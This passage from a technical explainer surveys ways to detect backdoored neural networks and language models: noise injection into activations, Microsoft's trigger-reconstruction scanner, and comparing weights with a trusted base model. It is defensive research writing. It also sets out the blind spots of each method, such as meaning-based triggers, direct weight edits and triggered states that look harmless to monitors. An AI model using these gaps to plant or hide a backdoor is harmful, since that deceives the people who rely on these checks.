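A tester can also disturb the activations directly, without finding an input that would produce them. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, keep the input and weights fixed and add random noise after each activation function:

new activation = φ(z) + σ·ξ

where φ is the activation function, ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. They repeat this many times and count the predicted classes.

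As σ grows, the noise grows, but the input's influence stays bounded. Ren and colleagues prove that the distribution of predictions eventually depends only on the network. The biases also become negligible, so the probe can activate units in later layers that large negative biases keep silent on normal data.

In tests with five backdoor attacks and three kinds of network, clean networks' predictions under noise were spread over many classes, while nearly all the predictions of backdoored networks were the attacker's target class. Networks with leaky ReLU or GELU behaved similarly. The effect was weaker in DeiT, an image transformer, where the predictions concentrated only partly and spread out again with more noise.

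The example network shows how the probe can fail. With very large noise, the network's score is roughly σ·(ξ1 − 4·ξ2 + ξ3), which is positive half the time. Replacing h3 with the attacker's unit changes this to σ·(ξ1 − 4·ξ2 − 2·ξ3), which is also positive half the time, so the probe can't tell the two networks apart. A second layer of ReLU units would set negative sums to zero, and the noise could then consistently favour one class. This may partly explain why the effect was stronger in deeper networks, which Ren and colleagues attribute to those networks' greater capacity.

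All five attacks in these tests trained the backdoor into the network. Editing one unit per layer by hand might shift the noisy predictions much less. A clean network could also favour one class, for example because that class was very common in its training set.

### Searching for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the three regularities it relies on.

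Language models memorize some of their training data, and models with backdoors tend to leak the poisoned examples in particular. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, collects the text it produces and picks out suspicious fragments. It then tests how the model responds to each fragment. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output more predictable. If eight next tokens are equally likely, their entropy is 3 bits, but if the trigger forces one fixed reply, the entropy falls to nearly zero.

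Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In some models, a single token of the original trigger worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative words worked as triggers and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes the trigger easier for the scanner to find, but it also means that blocking one exact phrase doesn't disable the backdoor.

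Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The output varies in models that write insecure code when triggered, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six such cases.

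*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about leaked data on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested only one step of the scanner, but it suggests that triggers defined by meaning leak much less than fixed phrases do. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, using methods that could start from the hidden action. These methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

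The scanner would probably also miss edits made directly to the weights. A model that was never trained on poisoned examples cannot leak them. The Lazarus edits are in the last feed-forward layer, after the attention layers, so they don't change the model's attention to the trigger before its first word of output. They would still make the output more predictable, but the scanner could detect this only if it already had the trigger.

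A backdoor can be detected without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work that used simple linear classifiers on a model's activations to detect when hidden behaviour was about to start. The classifiers ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, although they had not been trained on the trigger. However, the models in that work were built specifically for testing. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, harmful requests with a trigger produced internal states close to those of harmless requests, so a monitor that looks for unusual states could miss them.

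### Comparing weights with a trusted original

Comparing weights doesn't require activating the backdoor, and a direct edit to a few units stands out even if the owner has also fine-tuned the network. In the example network, the edit moved h3's incoming weights by a distance of about 11. Fine-tuning that changed every incoming weight by 0.05 would move each unit's weights by only about 0.07.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every saved version of a model with its declared base model in this way, before deployment and after each update. Repeating the comparison matters because someone could tamper with a model after it passes. The method doesn't assume which units are quiet, so it also works for gated units that never output exactly zero.

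However, legitimate further training also changes the weights, and a backdoor learned from poisoned data during that training may be spread thinly over many units. The comparison will show that the weights changed but not which changes are harmful. Nor can the comparison reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. A company that receives only a finished network, as in the outsourcing case that Liu and colleagues studied, has no trusted original to compare it with.
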